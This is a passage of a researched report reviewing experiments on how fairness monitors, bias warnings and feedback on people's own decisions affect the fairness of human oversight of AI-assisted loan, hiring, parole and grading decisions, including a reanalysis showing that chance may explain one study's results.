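advice for B ≥ human rate for B, for every type of applicant

advice for A ≤ human rate for A, for every type of applicant

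overall gap in the advice ≤ overall gap in the human decisions

In the example, advising 45 approvals from each group would work if all applicants were of one type. A decision-maker who followed the advice only for A would approve 45 from A and 40 from B, and one who followed it only for B would approve 50 from A and 45 from B. Either way, the gap falls to 5 points. Advising any equal number from 40 to 50 is safe, but advising 55 fails because it raises approvals for the better-off group. The third condition excludes advice that overshoots, such as 40 approvals from A and 60 from B.

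The words "every type" matter because officers can be selective within a group too. Suppose half of each group are graduates. Without the AI, officers approve 35 graduates and 15 non-graduates from A, and 30 graduates and 10 non-graduates from B. The AI recommends approving 40 graduates and 5 non-graduates from A, and 35 graduates and 10 non-graduates from B. Its advice looks safe because it would approve 45 from each group. But if officers accept it only for A's graduates, they will approve 55 from A and 40 from B, a gap of 15 points again.

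Ge and colleagues prove the theorem for equality of opportunity, which requires equal approval rates among people who deserve approval. They also show that selective acceptance causes a similar problem for demographic parity and other common definitions of fairness.

The guarantee limits what the advice can recommend. Even if 55 people in each group would repay their loans, safe advice can recommend at most 50 approvals from A, so at least five good applicants lose out. If the officers already treat both groups equally, the only safe advice is to do what they would have done anyway. The designer must also estimate how the officers decide without help. If that estimate is off by up to 2 points for each type of applicant, the final gap could be as much as 8 points wider than the original, which would nearly double the gap in the example.

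Ge and colleagues simulated different kinds of advice for 170 judges in Virginia, where a risk tool had identified low-risk offenders since 2002 so that judges could keep them out of prison. A conventionally fair algorithm improved fairness on average but made sentencing less fair for 14 percent of judges, compared with 54 percent for an algorithm built purely for accuracy. With advice that met the three conditions, fairness fell negligibly, and for only two judges. The judges whose decisions became least fair had accepted the algorithm more often for White defendants when it was more lenient than they were. The simulation assumes that judges would accept or reject the new advice as they had the real tool's, which nobody has tested.

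A fairness monitor would have trouble meeting these conditions. A monitor that flags only rejections can only increase approvals, which is safe for group B but not for group A. To be safe whatever the overseer does, it would have to flag rejections in B and approvals in A. But then it would treat similar people differently based on their group, which is what a monitor like Unica's is supposed to detect.

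An overseer can also follow a tool's advice for everyone and still keep her bias. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows how this can happen when the advice ignores group membership. Suppose an overseer expects men to average 70 on a test and women 60, when both average 66. A tool that doesn't use gender reports an average of 66, one point above the 65 she expected overall. She raises both estimates by a point, to 71 and 61, and the gap of 10 remains. If the tool reported 66 for men and 66 for women, she would have a reason to close the gap. In the model, her final gap is then a weighted average of the gap she expected and the true gap, with more weight on the true gap as the tool's data grow.

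Their experiment partly supports this. They asked 1,241 people online to predict strangers' scores on a maths test, given each person's age, gender and education and the average score of similar people. When the averages ignored gender, participants predicted higher scores for men, although the women had done better. When men and women had separate averages, the predicted difference was indistinguishable from zero. The results are preliminary, though, and participants seem to have misjudged how education and age relate to scores rather than underrated women. Among men and women of similar age and education, participants predicted about equal scores when the averages ignored gender, and separate averages increased the difference. Information about groups can therefore correct an overseer's false belief about averages and still lead her to treat similar individuals differently.

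### When most flags are wrong

In the example monitor, 40 of the 135 flags are correct. An overseer's aversion to it would depend on her early experience with it. If she checks five flags at random, there is about a 17 percent chance that all five are wrong, and she might give up on the monitor before seeing a correct flag. The evidence for this is mixed, since in the emissions experiment three wrong figures at the start made no clear difference to how well people checked the rest.

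Alert fatigue is the safer prediction, because a low share of true alarms has produced it elsewhere. If the overseer acts on 40 of the flags without telling correct ones from false ones, she would correct about 12 of the 50 unfair decisions and overturn about 28 fair ones. Nora, who has no monitor and reads every file, corrects 25 but overturns 114 fair ones. So a fatigued overseer with a monitor could correct about half as many unfair decisions as someone without one, while overturning about a quarter as many fair ones.

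Selective adherence becomes more dangerous as fatigue sets in, because an overseer who acts on only some flags can choose which ones to follow. Suppose there are 500 applicants in each of two groups, and the monitor raises 135 flags, all about rejections and half for each group. If an overseer acts on 40 flags, all for group A, she will approve 40 more people from A and no more from B, shifting the gap between the groups by 8 points in A's favour. She would still have overridden about 70 percent of the flags, the same share as an overseer with perfect judgement.

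## Do warnings about an AI's bias make people's decisions fairer?

Warning people that an AI is biased makes them more suspicious of it, but so far no experiment has clearly shown that it makes them better at finding the unfair decisions. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals knew about the AI's bias, but their decisions still reflected some of it. Everyone who used that AI had been warned, though, so the experiment couldn't measure the warning's effect.

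Other researchers have compared people's decisions with and without information about bias. They wrote the warnings themselves, or used charts and highlighted words that made an AI look biased. These studies are more relevant to fairness flags than studies of aircraft or X-rays, but none used a working fairness monitor, so applying their results to monitors is still partly an inference.

### Warning people about a biased loan program

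*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) came closest to testing the kind of flag a group monitor raises. The researchers recruited 369 people online in the United States to judge whether 20 loan applicants would repay on time, and excluded 19 participants who failed more than one attention check. Participants saw the size and purpose of each loan, the applicant's occupation, employment status and home state, and an AI's prediction. They also saw either the applicant's gender or the university the applicant attended.

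The researchers used real loans but invented the applicants' genders and universities. They assigned genders so that 60 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women had repaid on time, then trained the AI on these records so that it would learn to favour men. One version of the AI used gender directly, while the other used university as a proxy for gender and counted women's colleges against an applicant.

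In each round of ten applicants, the AI predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women. The women's rate was two-thirds of the men's, well below the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Overturning one of the three "late" predictions for women would have made the rates equal.

About 60 percent of participants saw an explanation beside every prediction, a bar chart of how strongly each fact had pushed the AI towards "on time" or "late". The others saw only the prediction. After the first ten applicants, everyone read a warning that the AI had accepted 60 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women, which broke the four-fifths rule. Some participants with the university version also saw which universities mostly women attended, while the others with that version got only a general example of how a hiring program could use zip codes as a stand-in for race.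 Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

The table shows the change in acceptance rates, in percentage points, and the change in the ratio of the women's rate to the men's. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| What changed | What the AI used | Women accepted | Men accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations, before any warning | Gender | −13* | −4 | −0.13* |
| Explanations, before any warning | University | −7* | 0 | −0.10* |
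| Warning, without explanations | Gender | +6 | 0 | +0.09 |
| Warning, without explanations | University | +3 | +1 | +0.04 |
| Warning and list of universities, without explanations | University | +8 | +1 | +0.06 |
| Warning, with explanations | Gender | +8* | +2 | +0.09 |
| Warning, with explanations | University | +7* | 0 | +0.10* |
| Warning and list of universities, with explanations | University | +10* | −3 | +0.16* |

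Explanations alone made decisions less fair. When the AI used gender, participants with explanations accepted women at a rate 13 percentage points lower than participants without them, or about two fewer women per round for every three participants. Yet they were much better at recognising the bias. They rated the AI's fairness 0.9 points lower on a five-point scale and were 33 percentage points more likely to give unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with it. When the AI used universities, participants with explanations were no better at noticing the bias but still accepted fewer women.

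A warning without explanations had no measurable effect on decisions. Participants who also saw the list of universities rated the AI as less fair but didn't accept significantly more women. When participants also had explanations, the warning raised women's acceptance by 7 to 10 points.

The warning seems mainly to have undone the harm that the explanations caused, so these results don't show that overseers need both. When the study compared people who had both with people who had neither, the ratio differed by only 0.01 in the gender version and by −0.03 or +0.03 in the university versions, and none of these differences was significant. Goyal and colleagues don't recommend the combination to anyone whose main goal is fairer decisions.

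It's also uncertain whether the warning's effect depended on the explanations. In the gender version, the warning raised the ratio by an estimated 0.09 with or without them, and neither result was significant. Women's acceptance rose by 8 points with explanations and 6 without. Only the first increase was significant, but that may be because the group with explanations was larger (68 people versus 51). The case for combining warnings with explanations depends on the university version, where the estimates differ more.

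Another problem is that everyone received the warning between the two rounds. With no unwarned group for comparison, practice could explain some of the change. Participants had also just answered a question about whether the AI was fair to both genders, which was itself a strong hint.

### Why people recognised the bias and left it alone

A warning about a group shows an overseer that something is wrong with the overall pattern of decisions, but not which decision to change. Participants in the loan experiment judged applicants one at a time, so they couldn't compare the three rejected women and choose the strongest. One participant suspected that an applicant had attended a women's college but didn't know how to tell whether the prediction was discriminatory. Others had seen the list of universities but couldn't remember which were women's colleges.

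The explanations gave people reasons to accept the biased predictions. After the warning, one participant accepted a prediction that a woman would repay late, because the chart had more negative bars than positive ones. Without the bar for gender, the positive bars would have outnumbered the negative ones. In the university version, some participants with explanations called women's colleges bad schools, while those without explanations relied on their own ideas of prestige. People could agree with the bias without feeling that they were discriminating, because it looked like an ordinary judgement about education.

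Some participants deferred to the AI. One wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Participants who trusted AI more in general made less fair decisions before the warning. They were also less likely to notice the bias when it came through universities. The link between trust and unfair decisions weakened after the warning.

Goyal and colleagues used a five-point scale and counted "neutral" as agreement with the AI, which makes the failure look somewhat worse than it was. Many participants who mentioned the bias against women's colleges still chose "neutral" or agreed with the AI. Counting "neutral" as agreement is realistic, though, for an office where the AI's score stands unless somebody overturns it.

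It is also unclear whether participants should have corrected the predictions. Goyal and colleagues assigned genders so that women repaid late more often in the data, so accepting more women usually meant accepting more late payers. In the university version, the warning combined with explanations lowered accuracy by about two points and raised the share of late payers that people accepted by about five points. The researchers intended the records to represent a biased history, and if the records are biased, accuracy against them is a poor standard. But a participant who took the records at face value had a reason to leave the AI's predictions alone. A person overseeing a real AI system has the same problem when a monitor flags a gap in acceptance rates between groups, because the gap alone doesn't show what caused it.

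### More objections, but no better ones

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether signs of bias help people find an AI's mistakes. They asked 600 people online to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each belonged to a professor or a teacher. An AI recommended an answer for each biography. It was right about eight, and its six mistakes followed gender stereotypes: it labeled three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors.

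A third of the participants saw only the recommendations. Another third also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI, which were about the job, such as "faculty" or "kindergarten". For the last third, the highlighted words were associated with gender, such as pronouns, "husband" or "wife". All three groups saw the same recommendations, although two different models produced the highlights.

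The gendered highlights worked like an informal warning. Participants who saw them rated the AI's fairness at 2.5 out of 5, while those who saw job-related highlights rated it 3.5. Those who saw the gendered highlights were also 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI, according to *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga's summary from the University of Texas.

But participants overrode correct recommendations as well as wrong ones. Harmful overrides were significantly more common with gendered highlights than with no highlights. Accuracy was between 57 and 59 percent in every group, and the AI alone would have scored 57 percent. People who considered the AI least fair overrode 52 percent of its recommendations, while those who considered it fairest overrode 31 percent, and the ratio of helpful to harmful overrides was about the same throughout. Signs of bias seem to have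 made people more willing to override the AI without making them better at telling when it was wrong.

The extra overrides did not visibly reduce accuracy, partly because the researchers had chosen biographies on which the AI did badly. If an AI were right 95 percent of the time and people made the extra 4.5 overrides per 100 decisions regardless of whether its recommendations were right, about four of those overrides would turn a correct decision into a mistake.

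By one measure, the decisions still became fairer. Participants without highlights mistook 41 percent of the women professors for teachers, compared with 22 percent of the men, a gap of about 19 points. With gendered highlights, the gap shrank to about 10 points because participants made this mistake less often about women and more often about men, although each shift was small and uncertain.

Whether this is progress depends on what the oversight is for. If mistakes are unavoidable, there's a good argument for not letting them fall mainly on women. But an organisation that tracked only the gap between men and women would conclude that its overseers had learned to spot bias, when they had mostly redistributed their errors. A man wrongly demoted by a suspicious overseer would reasonably object that nothing in his own case justified it.

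The highlights about the job instead made the AI look fair, and the gaps between men and women widened, even though the AI's recommendations were just as biased as in the other groups. A group monitor could do better because it compares outcomes. It would have reported the same gap for both models on these 14 biographies, whichever words they had used. Overseers who judge fairness by looking for gendered words can easily miss bias that arises from neutral-looking ones.

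### Bias that remains after the AI is gone

People may also keep some of an AI's bias after they stop using it. Wang, Liang and Yin (2023), in *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*, measured how fair people's decisions were when bidding in a rental housing market, both with help from an AI that could be biased and afterwards. According to Goyal and colleagues, explanations led participants to make less fair decisions, and the effect persisted after the AI's predictions and explanations were removed.

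This experiment tested explanations of a biased AI, not warnings about one, so its relevance to monitors is indirect. If the effect also occurs in offices, though, warnings may come too late. A group monitor may need weeks of decisions before it can raise a reliable flag, and by then the overseers may have picked up the program's bias. Switching the program off then might not restore their earlier judgement. It isn't known how long the effect would last in real work, or whether an early warning would prevent it.

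### A chart of the AI's bias

The most recent experiment appears to show a much clearer benefit. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 people in the United States to grant or deny parole. Half were Black and half white, with equal numbers of men and women in each group. The researchers based the parole candidates on real criminal records and used each history for candidates of both races and sexes, so race and sex did not help predict who would reoffend. They added names and photographs to make the cases feel more real.

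Every participant worked in three conditions, in varying order. In one they decided alone, in another they saw an AI's recommendation to grant or deny parole, and in the third they also saw a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. A dashed line marked the size and direction of the bias, bars showed how much each item of data contributed to it, and a pop-up note described the consequences for the people affected.

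The AI and its bias were fictional. The researchers balanced the recommendations to be right half the time and equally often for each group, so participants had no bias to correct. A random-number generator produced the charts, half showing a small bias and half a large one. The charts therefore contained no useful information about the recommendations.

Even so, the gaps between groups were smaller with the chart. When participants decided alone, their accuracy differed by an average of 26.6 points between Black and white candidates. With the AI the gap was 16.7 points, and with the AI and the chart it was 11.1. Gaps between men and women shrank in the same way, although the chart concerned only ethnicity. Overall accuracy was about 60 percent in all three conditions.

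The chart had no measurable effect on how closely people followed the AI. They agreed with 58.9 percent of its recommendations without the chart and 56.6 percent with it, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.305). Someone who ignored the AI would have agreed with it about half the time, so there wasn't much automation bias for the chart to reduce.

Participants also found the chart harder to use. On a standard usability scale from 0 to 100, they rated the system 75.8 when working alone, 72.8 with the AI and 65.2 with the chart. They correctly identified the amount of bias in the charts 65 percent of the time and its direction 60 percent of the time. Daish and colleagues call this a high degree of understanding, which seems generous given that participants had watched a video explaining the charts.

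Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made people fairer, but say they don't know why a chart with no useful information would do so.

### Could chance explain the smaller gaps?

A simpler explanation is that participants made only 8 decisions alone, but 16 with the AI and 32 with the AI and the chart. The researchers measured each person's gap as an absolute difference, which can't be negative, so even someone who treats both groups identically will usually show a gap by chance. That gap tends to be larger when there are fewer decisions.

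The effect is easy to calculate, although the following calculation is not in the paper. Suppose a participant has no bias at all and judges every candidate correctly with a probability of 60 percent. Working alone, this person sees four Black and four white candidates. The number of correct decisions for each group follows the binomial distribution:

| Correct decisions out of 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
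|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 2.6% | 15.4% | 34.6% | 34.6% | 13.0% |

The two groups come out equal 28 percent of the time and otherwise differ by at least one decision, or 25 points. The average gap, weighting each possible gap by its probability, is 27 points.

A formula gives nearly the same answer for any number of decisions:

average gap ≈ 0.8 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ *m*)

Here *m* is the number of decisions about each group, 0.6 is the chance of being right and 0.4 the chance of being wrong. The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the groups, and multiplying it by 0.8 gives the average absolute difference, or gap. Quadrupling the number of decisions halves the average gap. The exact distribution gives average gaps of 27, 19 and 14 points for 4, 8 and 16 decisions about each group.

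| Condition | Decisions in total | Reported gap by sex | Reported gap by race | Average gap from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 24.5 | 26.6 | 27 |
| With the AI | 16 | 17.2 | 16.7 | 19 |
| With the AI and the chart | 32 | 11.0 | 11.1 | 14 |

Chance alone would therefore produce almost the whole pattern. The gaps fell by about 6 points between the last two conditions, and chance would produce a fall of about 5.5. In every condition, the reported gaps are no larger than we would expect by chance. There is no sign in these figures that participants judged one group more accurately than the other, even when they worked alone, so there may have been no bias for the chart to remove.

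The reported gaps are mostly a little smaller than the calculation predicts, probably because some candidates were easier to judge than others. If people judged half of the candidates correctly 80 percent of the time and the other half 40 percent of the time, overall accuracy would still be 60 percent, but the average gaps from chance would fall to about 24, 18 and 13 points.

The paper's other measures have the same weakness, and some are worse. The researchers could measure how often people wrongly denied parole only among candidates who didn't reoffend. A participant working alone saw two such candidates of each race, so the gap between races could only be 0, 50 or 100 percentage points. For all ten gaps in the paper, the conditions with more decisions had smaller gaps.

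One of the improvements was in the share of parole denials that were correct, rather than in a gap between groups. This share rose from 45 percent when people worked alone to 53 percent with the AI and 63 percent with the chart. The 45 percent is oddly low, because half of the candidates had reoffended, so denying parole at random would be correct about half the time, and these participants were right in 60 percent of their decisions overall. One possible explanation is that some people working alone denied parole to nobody, or to nobody in one of the groups, and the analysis counted this as a score of zero. This would happen most often in the conditions where people made the fewest decisions, and the score would then rise from condition to condition without any improvement in judgement.

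Daish and colleagues anticipated a problem with the unequal numbers. They report running a simulation on synthetic data before the experiment and finding that the variability from this design was non-significant. They don't describe the simulation further, so it's hard to tell why it didn't reveal the effect above. It may have tested average accuracy instead of absolute gaps, and only the gaps depend on the number of decisions.

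The researchers had a sensible reason for using absolute gaps. If some participants favoured Black candidates and others favoured white ones, the two biases would cancel out in an ordinary average. But to compare the conditions fairly, the gaps have to come from equal numbers of decisions. The 32 decisions in the chart condition consist of four sets of the same eight types of candidate, and the 16 in the AI condition consist of two. The researchers could therefore calculate the gaps within each set of eight, without running the experiment again.

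The charts may have had some effect, but the experiment isn't good evidence of one because chance could explain the results. A real effect would show that reminding people of bias changes how they decide, whether or not the reminder is accurate. It wouldn't show that people can use a fairness flag well, because the charts were random.

### Has anyone tested a monitor on overseers?

In 2023, Biewer and colleagues planned an experiment in which people would make hiring decisions with and without their fairness monitor. The results don't seem to have been published as of December 2026, nor do those of any other controlled test of overseers using a working monitor.

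In recent research on monitors in hiring, He and colleagues built a dashboard with a job platform that shows how to calculate fairness figures. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (2026) examines whether people would accept fairness checks by a third party if nobody stored candidates' full personal data. Neither project measures what an overseer does after seeing a flag.

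Nobody has tested whether a monitor makes human oversight effective. This matters in practice because Biewer and colleagues argue that organisations are legally obliged to use technical measures like their monitor if this is the only way to ensure the effective oversight that EU law requires.

None of the existing experiments gave people flags that were right about some decisions and wrong about others, so we can't tell from them whether people can distinguish a correct flag from a false alarm. The warning in the loan experiment was always true, but it was about a group rather than individual decisions. The highlighted words in the biographies didn't separate good recommendations from bad ones, and the parole charts were random. We also can't tell from these experiments whether people relax when a monitor raises no flag, which was the more worrying result among the mammogram readers.

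A direct test wouldn't have to be much larger than these experiments. Suppose 5 percent of decisions are unfair, and people correct half of those without a monitor and 60 percent with one. By the standard formula, researchers would need about 390 unfair decisions in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If each participant reviewed 40 files, two of them with unfair decisions, that would take about 195 people per group. The real number would be somewhat higher because decisions by the same person tend to resemble each other, but Schoeffer and colleagues recruited 600 people.

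Researchers could save money by making half of the decisions unfair, because each person would have fewer files to read. But this would also make the monitor look better, since about 89 percent of the flags in the earlier example would be right, instead of about 30 percent. Participants who accepted every flag would seem to have excellent judgement, and the trial would leave out many of the false alarms they would face in a real office.

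## Do people decide more fairly when shown their own bias?

A monitor can also check the human overseer instead of the AI. It would show Unica a pattern in her own decisions and leave her to decide what to do about it. In one experiment, software reported people's own decisions back to them in this way. Other evidence comes from teachers, basketball referees, office workers and academic reviewers, none of whom used a fairness monitor, so applying those results to monitors is an inference.

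### What it takes to correct a bias

In 1994 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke argued that people need four things to correct a biased judgement. Suppose Unica admits 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women whose files are about equally strong. She has to be aware that gender may be affecting her decisions, and she has to want to correct this. She also has to know the direction and size of the bias, here about ten fewer places for every 100 women. Finally, she has to be able to adjust, which means finding the women she should have admitted.

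Simply telling people about a bias has unpredictable effects. Econlib (2010) quotes Wilson and Brekke's review of earlier experiments, where doing so sometimes removed the bias and sometimes led people to correct too little. People who know they are biased, but not by how much, can only guess how far to correct.

A monitor that reports Unica's admission rates shows her the gap and its size. It can't make her care about the gap and doesn't identify which ten women to admit.

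### Showing people their own selection rates

Yang, Yamashita and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People*, tested whether people do better if software also helps them adjust. They asked 459 people on a Japanese crowdsourcing site to judge 100 invented profiles with photographs. Some participants played landlords and picked out applicants with high incomes, while others played loan officers and picked out applicants who were unlikely to repay. In the landlord task, the researchers measured unfairness as the rate of favourable decisions for white people minus the rate for non-white people. In the loan task, they subtracted the rate for women from the rate for men. Only people with a gap of at least three percentage points could continue, and 99 completed the experiment.

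Fifty of them saw only their own rates. A landlord might learn that he had predicted a high income for 25.4 percent of white people and 12.2 percent of non-white people. The other 49 saw their rates and received guidance from what the researchers called a "Fair AI".

To produce this guidance, the software fitted a statistical model to a participant's judgements to estimate how much weight she gave to each fact, such as age or occupation. It then fitted a second model to the same judgements, with a penalty for unequal rates, to estimate how she would judge if she were fair. From the profiles she had already judged, it picked the five that would do most to move the first model towards the second. She might read that she had predicted a low income for a 50-year-old Asian man with a professional degree and should have predicted a high one. Colours showed which facts she seemed to rely on and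 which the second model used.

Everyone went through five rounds of feedback and practice, then made a final set of 100 judgements. Unfairness fell for many people in both groups, and the improvement did not differ significantly between the groups.

The guidance did change how people thought about their decisions. People who received it were more likely to say that the task had made them reconsider what fairness requires, and they were less confident that their own decisions were fair. They also changed more of the facts they said they relied on. Nineteen of the 49 noticed a specific habit, such as judging people by their education, compared with three of the 50 who saw only their rates. Most of those 50 adjusted how many people they picked from each group but kept their criteria.

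Only a few of the 49 participants followed the Fair AI just because it was an AI. Twenty-one accepted its criteria after examining them and finding them persuasive. Another 11 rejected its guidance, usually because they disagreed with its criteria, and four wanted to follow it but couldn't work out how. Some of the objections resemble the algorithm aversion that researchers have found with other kinds of advice. For example, one participant thought the best way to judge is "from a human perspective".

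Other objections were better. One participant asked why coming from Taiwan should count towards a high income and coming from the United States towards a low one. The second model is meant to produce equal rates for white and non-white people, and it can probably do this by giving higher scores to people from countries that few white people come from. That would satisfy demographic parity but treat two otherwise identical applicants differently because of where they were born.

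Fourteen of the 50 people who saw only their rates opposed the goal of equalising them, and one wrote that anyone who could afford the rent should get a favourable decision whatever their race. Yang and colleagues didn't see this hostility among people who received guidance, perhaps because they could argue with the coloured criteria instead.

### How much of the improvement would have happened anyway?

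Yang and colleagues selected people for their high unfairness scores on one test and had no comparison group without feedback. People selected for an extreme score usually score closer to the average the next time, even without any intervention (regression to the mean).

A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how large it could be. Suppose a participant in the landlord task has no racial bias and picks 20 percent of each group at random. If 37 of the 100 profiles are white, the gap between the two rates has a standard deviation of

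√(0.2 × 0.8 × (1/37 + 1/63)) ≈ 0.083

or about eight percentage points. This participant would have about a 36 percent chance of passing the three-point threshold by luck. Unbiased people who passed would have an average gap of nearly nine points on the first test and zero on the last, with no help from any software. Real judgements are steadier than random picks, so the true effect is probably smaller, and some participants surely were biased. But the fall in unfairness isn't good evidence that either kind of feedback worked. Regression to the mean should affect both groups equally, so the comparison between them still holds.

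The instructions also told participants to select the same proportion from each group, and the researchers offered a bonus for meeting accuracy and fairness targets. Even if the improvement was real, it may only show that people can hit a target when they're told what it is, paid for reaching it and shown how far away they are. Yang and colleagues also saw participants overcorrect in favour of non-white people or women.

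### Teachers who learned their own stereotype scores

Stronger evidence that feedback can change real decisions comes from a study in Italian middle schools that involved no AI. In *Revealing Stereotypes*, Alesina, Carlana and colleagues found that teachers gave immigrant students grades about 0.1 points lower, on a scale from 3 to 10, than native students with the same results on blindly marked national tests.

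In the 2016/17 school year, researchers gave teachers an implicit association test that measured how readily they linked immigrant names with words such as "lazy". They randomly assigned half of the 65 schools to an early group, whose teachers could receive their results by email shortly before setting mid-year grades. Teachers in the other schools could receive theirs within two weeks after grading. More than 80 percent of teachers chose to see their results.

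The gap between native and immigrant students' grades was 0.35 points smaller in the early group. Teachers there graded immigrants about 0.2 points higher and natives about 0.15 points lower, and immigrants were about six percentage points less likely to fail. The grades came from official records, and the teachers didn't know they were being collected, so they weren't just trying to impress the researchers.

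The teachers may have overcorrected. Alesina and colleagues estimate that the effect would be about 0.23 points under the more lenient grading at the end of the year, roughly twice the end-of-year gap that test results couldn't explain. The two figures come from different groups of students, however. In the working-paper version of *Revealing Stereotypes*, Alesina, Carlana and colleagues (2018) found that literature teachers' grades didn't depend on their stereotypes, yet all the teachers who learned their scores early raised immigrants' grades. They warn that feedback may affect people who weren't acting on a bias.

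A stereotype score is also a poor substitute for a record of someone's decisions. Each teacher took the test twice, once with boys' names and once with girls', and the correlation between the two scores was only 0.28. Teachers who got a worrying email may have been no more biased than colleagues who got a reassuring one. They could have responded just because the email made them think about immigrants right before they set grades.

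A second experiment, run online with 179 teachers, was designed to separate these explanations. Every teacher received a general message about bias in society, and half also learned their own score. About three weeks later, they graded ten short tests, four with immigrant names and six with native ones. On average, learning their score did not change the gap. But teachers with strong stereotypes reduced the gap only if they learned their score, and the effect came mainly from those whose score was worse than they had predicted.

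The statistical model predicts that teachers with no stereotype who got only the general message would grade immigrants 0.42 points *higher* than natives for the same work. If they also got their own score, the gap would be indistinguishable from zero. Few teachers had scores that low, so these predictions are extrapolations, but they fit Wilson and Brekke's account. People who learn only that bias exists may all correct for it by a similar amount, while those who learn its size can correct by the right amount.

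Making people more alert to bias can also lead them to see it where there is none. Yang and colleagues describe a video course that helped people detect sexist judgements but made them raise more false alarms, so they were no better overall. In *I followed what felt right, not what I was told* (2026), an AI nudged people towards prejudiced interpretations of scenes involving disabled people. Participants resisted the nudges and became more likely to recognise prejudice as harmful, but they also rated neutral scenes more negatively.

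### Referees who read about their own profession

In May 2007, American newspapers and television networks reported on a study that found National Basketball Association (NBA) referees called more fouls on players of a different race from their own. *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* (Pope, Price and Wolfers, 2014) compared the four seasons before this coverage with the four seasons after it.

Pope and colleagues measured how the gap in fouls between white and black players changed with the race of the three referees. Before the coverage, white players were called for 0.73 more fouls per 48 minutes than black players when no referee was white, and 0.44 more when all three were. Afterwards, the gaps were 0.48 and 0.47, so the referees' race no longer seemed to matter. Allowing for differences between individual players and referees, the researchers estimate that the bias fell from 0.23 extra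 fouls per 48 minutes, about 5 percent of the average, to zero.

Chance could still explain the fall, because the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a drop of about 0.49 fouls to a rise of about 0.02. There was also no comparison group, so anything else that changed in 2007 could have contributed.

Pope and colleagues checked whether the league had solved the problem in some other way. The referees who left had been no more biased than those who stayed, the share of racially mixed crews didn't rise after 2007, and league officials said they hadn't discussed the study with referees or changed their training. In the 2014 version, they conclude that referees most likely corrected themselves. The later published version of *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* is more cautious and adds that players may have adapted or that the league may have pressured referees. It calls the result "a new kind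 of Hawthorne effect", meaning that people behave differently when they know someone is watching.

If this is right, a monitor of human decisions could work mainly because overseers know someone will read its reports. The referees learned that their profession had a problem and that the public knew, but they learned nothing about their own records. Pope and colleagues leave open whether telling referees privately would have had the same effect.

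### A course that changed opinions more than behaviour

Chang, Milkman and colleagues (2019), in *The mixed effects of online diversity training*, found much less change in behaviour. They randomly assigned 3,016 employees of a global organisation to a one-hour course on stereotypes or to a similar course on other workplace skills. The stereotype course gave employees an implicit association test and feedback on their own results.

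By the end of the course, employees were modestly more supportive of women (about 0.15 standard deviations) and more willing to admit that they were as biased as other people (about 0.22). Some may have given the answers they thought the organisation wanted. Over the following months, the researchers measured behaviour through programmes that seemed unrelated to the course, in which employees could invite colleagues for informal mentoring, nominate someone for an award or offer to talk to a new recruit. The course had no significant overall effect on how often they chose women.

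Some groups did respond, including women in the United States, who invited about one extra woman for mentoring for every five who took the course. But many of those who took the course were seeking advice from senior colleagues rather than correcting their own bias.

Yang and colleagues argue that the results were weak because the course gave people awareness and motivation but didn't teach them how to adjust. This explanation doesn't fit very well, because the course taught strategies for overcoming stereotypes and let employees practise them on workplace scenarios. Timing seems at least as good an explanation. The Italian teachers in the early group received their results shortly before the decisions that the researchers measured, while the office workers had to remember the course weeks later, in situations nobody had linked to it. The two studies also measured very different behaviour,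 so this comparison can't settle the question.

### Automated comments on peer reviews

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger trial of automated feedback on human judgement, although it did not concern fairness. The trial took place in autumn 2024, during peer review for the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference. The researchers randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews to receive comments from software built on a language model. The software looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper had already answered and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers could ignore the comments, which only they and the conference's organisers could see.

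Reviewers revised 26.6 percent of the reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4 percent in the control group. The first figure excludes reviews that were selected but got no comments, mostly because the software found nothing to improve. Even if reviewers revised none of those, they revised 22 percent of all selected reviews. Some of the effect may come from reviewers being reminded of their reviews, since the control group received no message.

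Thakkar and colleagues estimate that reviewers adopted only 17.7 percent of nearly 70,000 comments. Among reviewers who revised their reviews, those who received fewer comments adopted a larger share of them. Two researchers compared 100 pairs of original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89 percent of the time. But this sample included only reviewers who had adopted more than 60 percent of their comments, so the result shows that the advice was usually good when reviewers took it.

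Average scores and the share of papers accepted didn't change significantly, but the software wasn't designed to change them and never saw the reviewers' scores. The trial therefore shows that people will improve how they explain a judgement, not that they will reconsider it. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed and interviewed reviewers who had received the comments. The reviewers welcomed help with clarity but resisted comments that challenged their judgement. Feedback about bias always challenges someone's judgement, so overseers would probably be less receptive to it than the 17.7 percent suggests.

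### Closing the gap without judging better

Feedback on an overseer's own record avoids one form of automation bias, accepting wrong advice about a particular case. A monitor that reports only Unica's admission rates gives her no advice on individual applicants, but she can still trust the measure too much.

Suppose 30 of the 100 men and 30 of the 100 women who apply to her are qualified. Unica admits 24 qualified men and 14 qualified women, plus six unqualified people of each gender. The monitor reports that she admits 30 percent of men and 20 percent of women, and she wants to close the gap. She could do this in several ways:

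| What Unica does | Men admitted | Women admitted | Qualified people rejected | Unqualified people admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 20 | 22 | 12 |
| Admits ten more women at random | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
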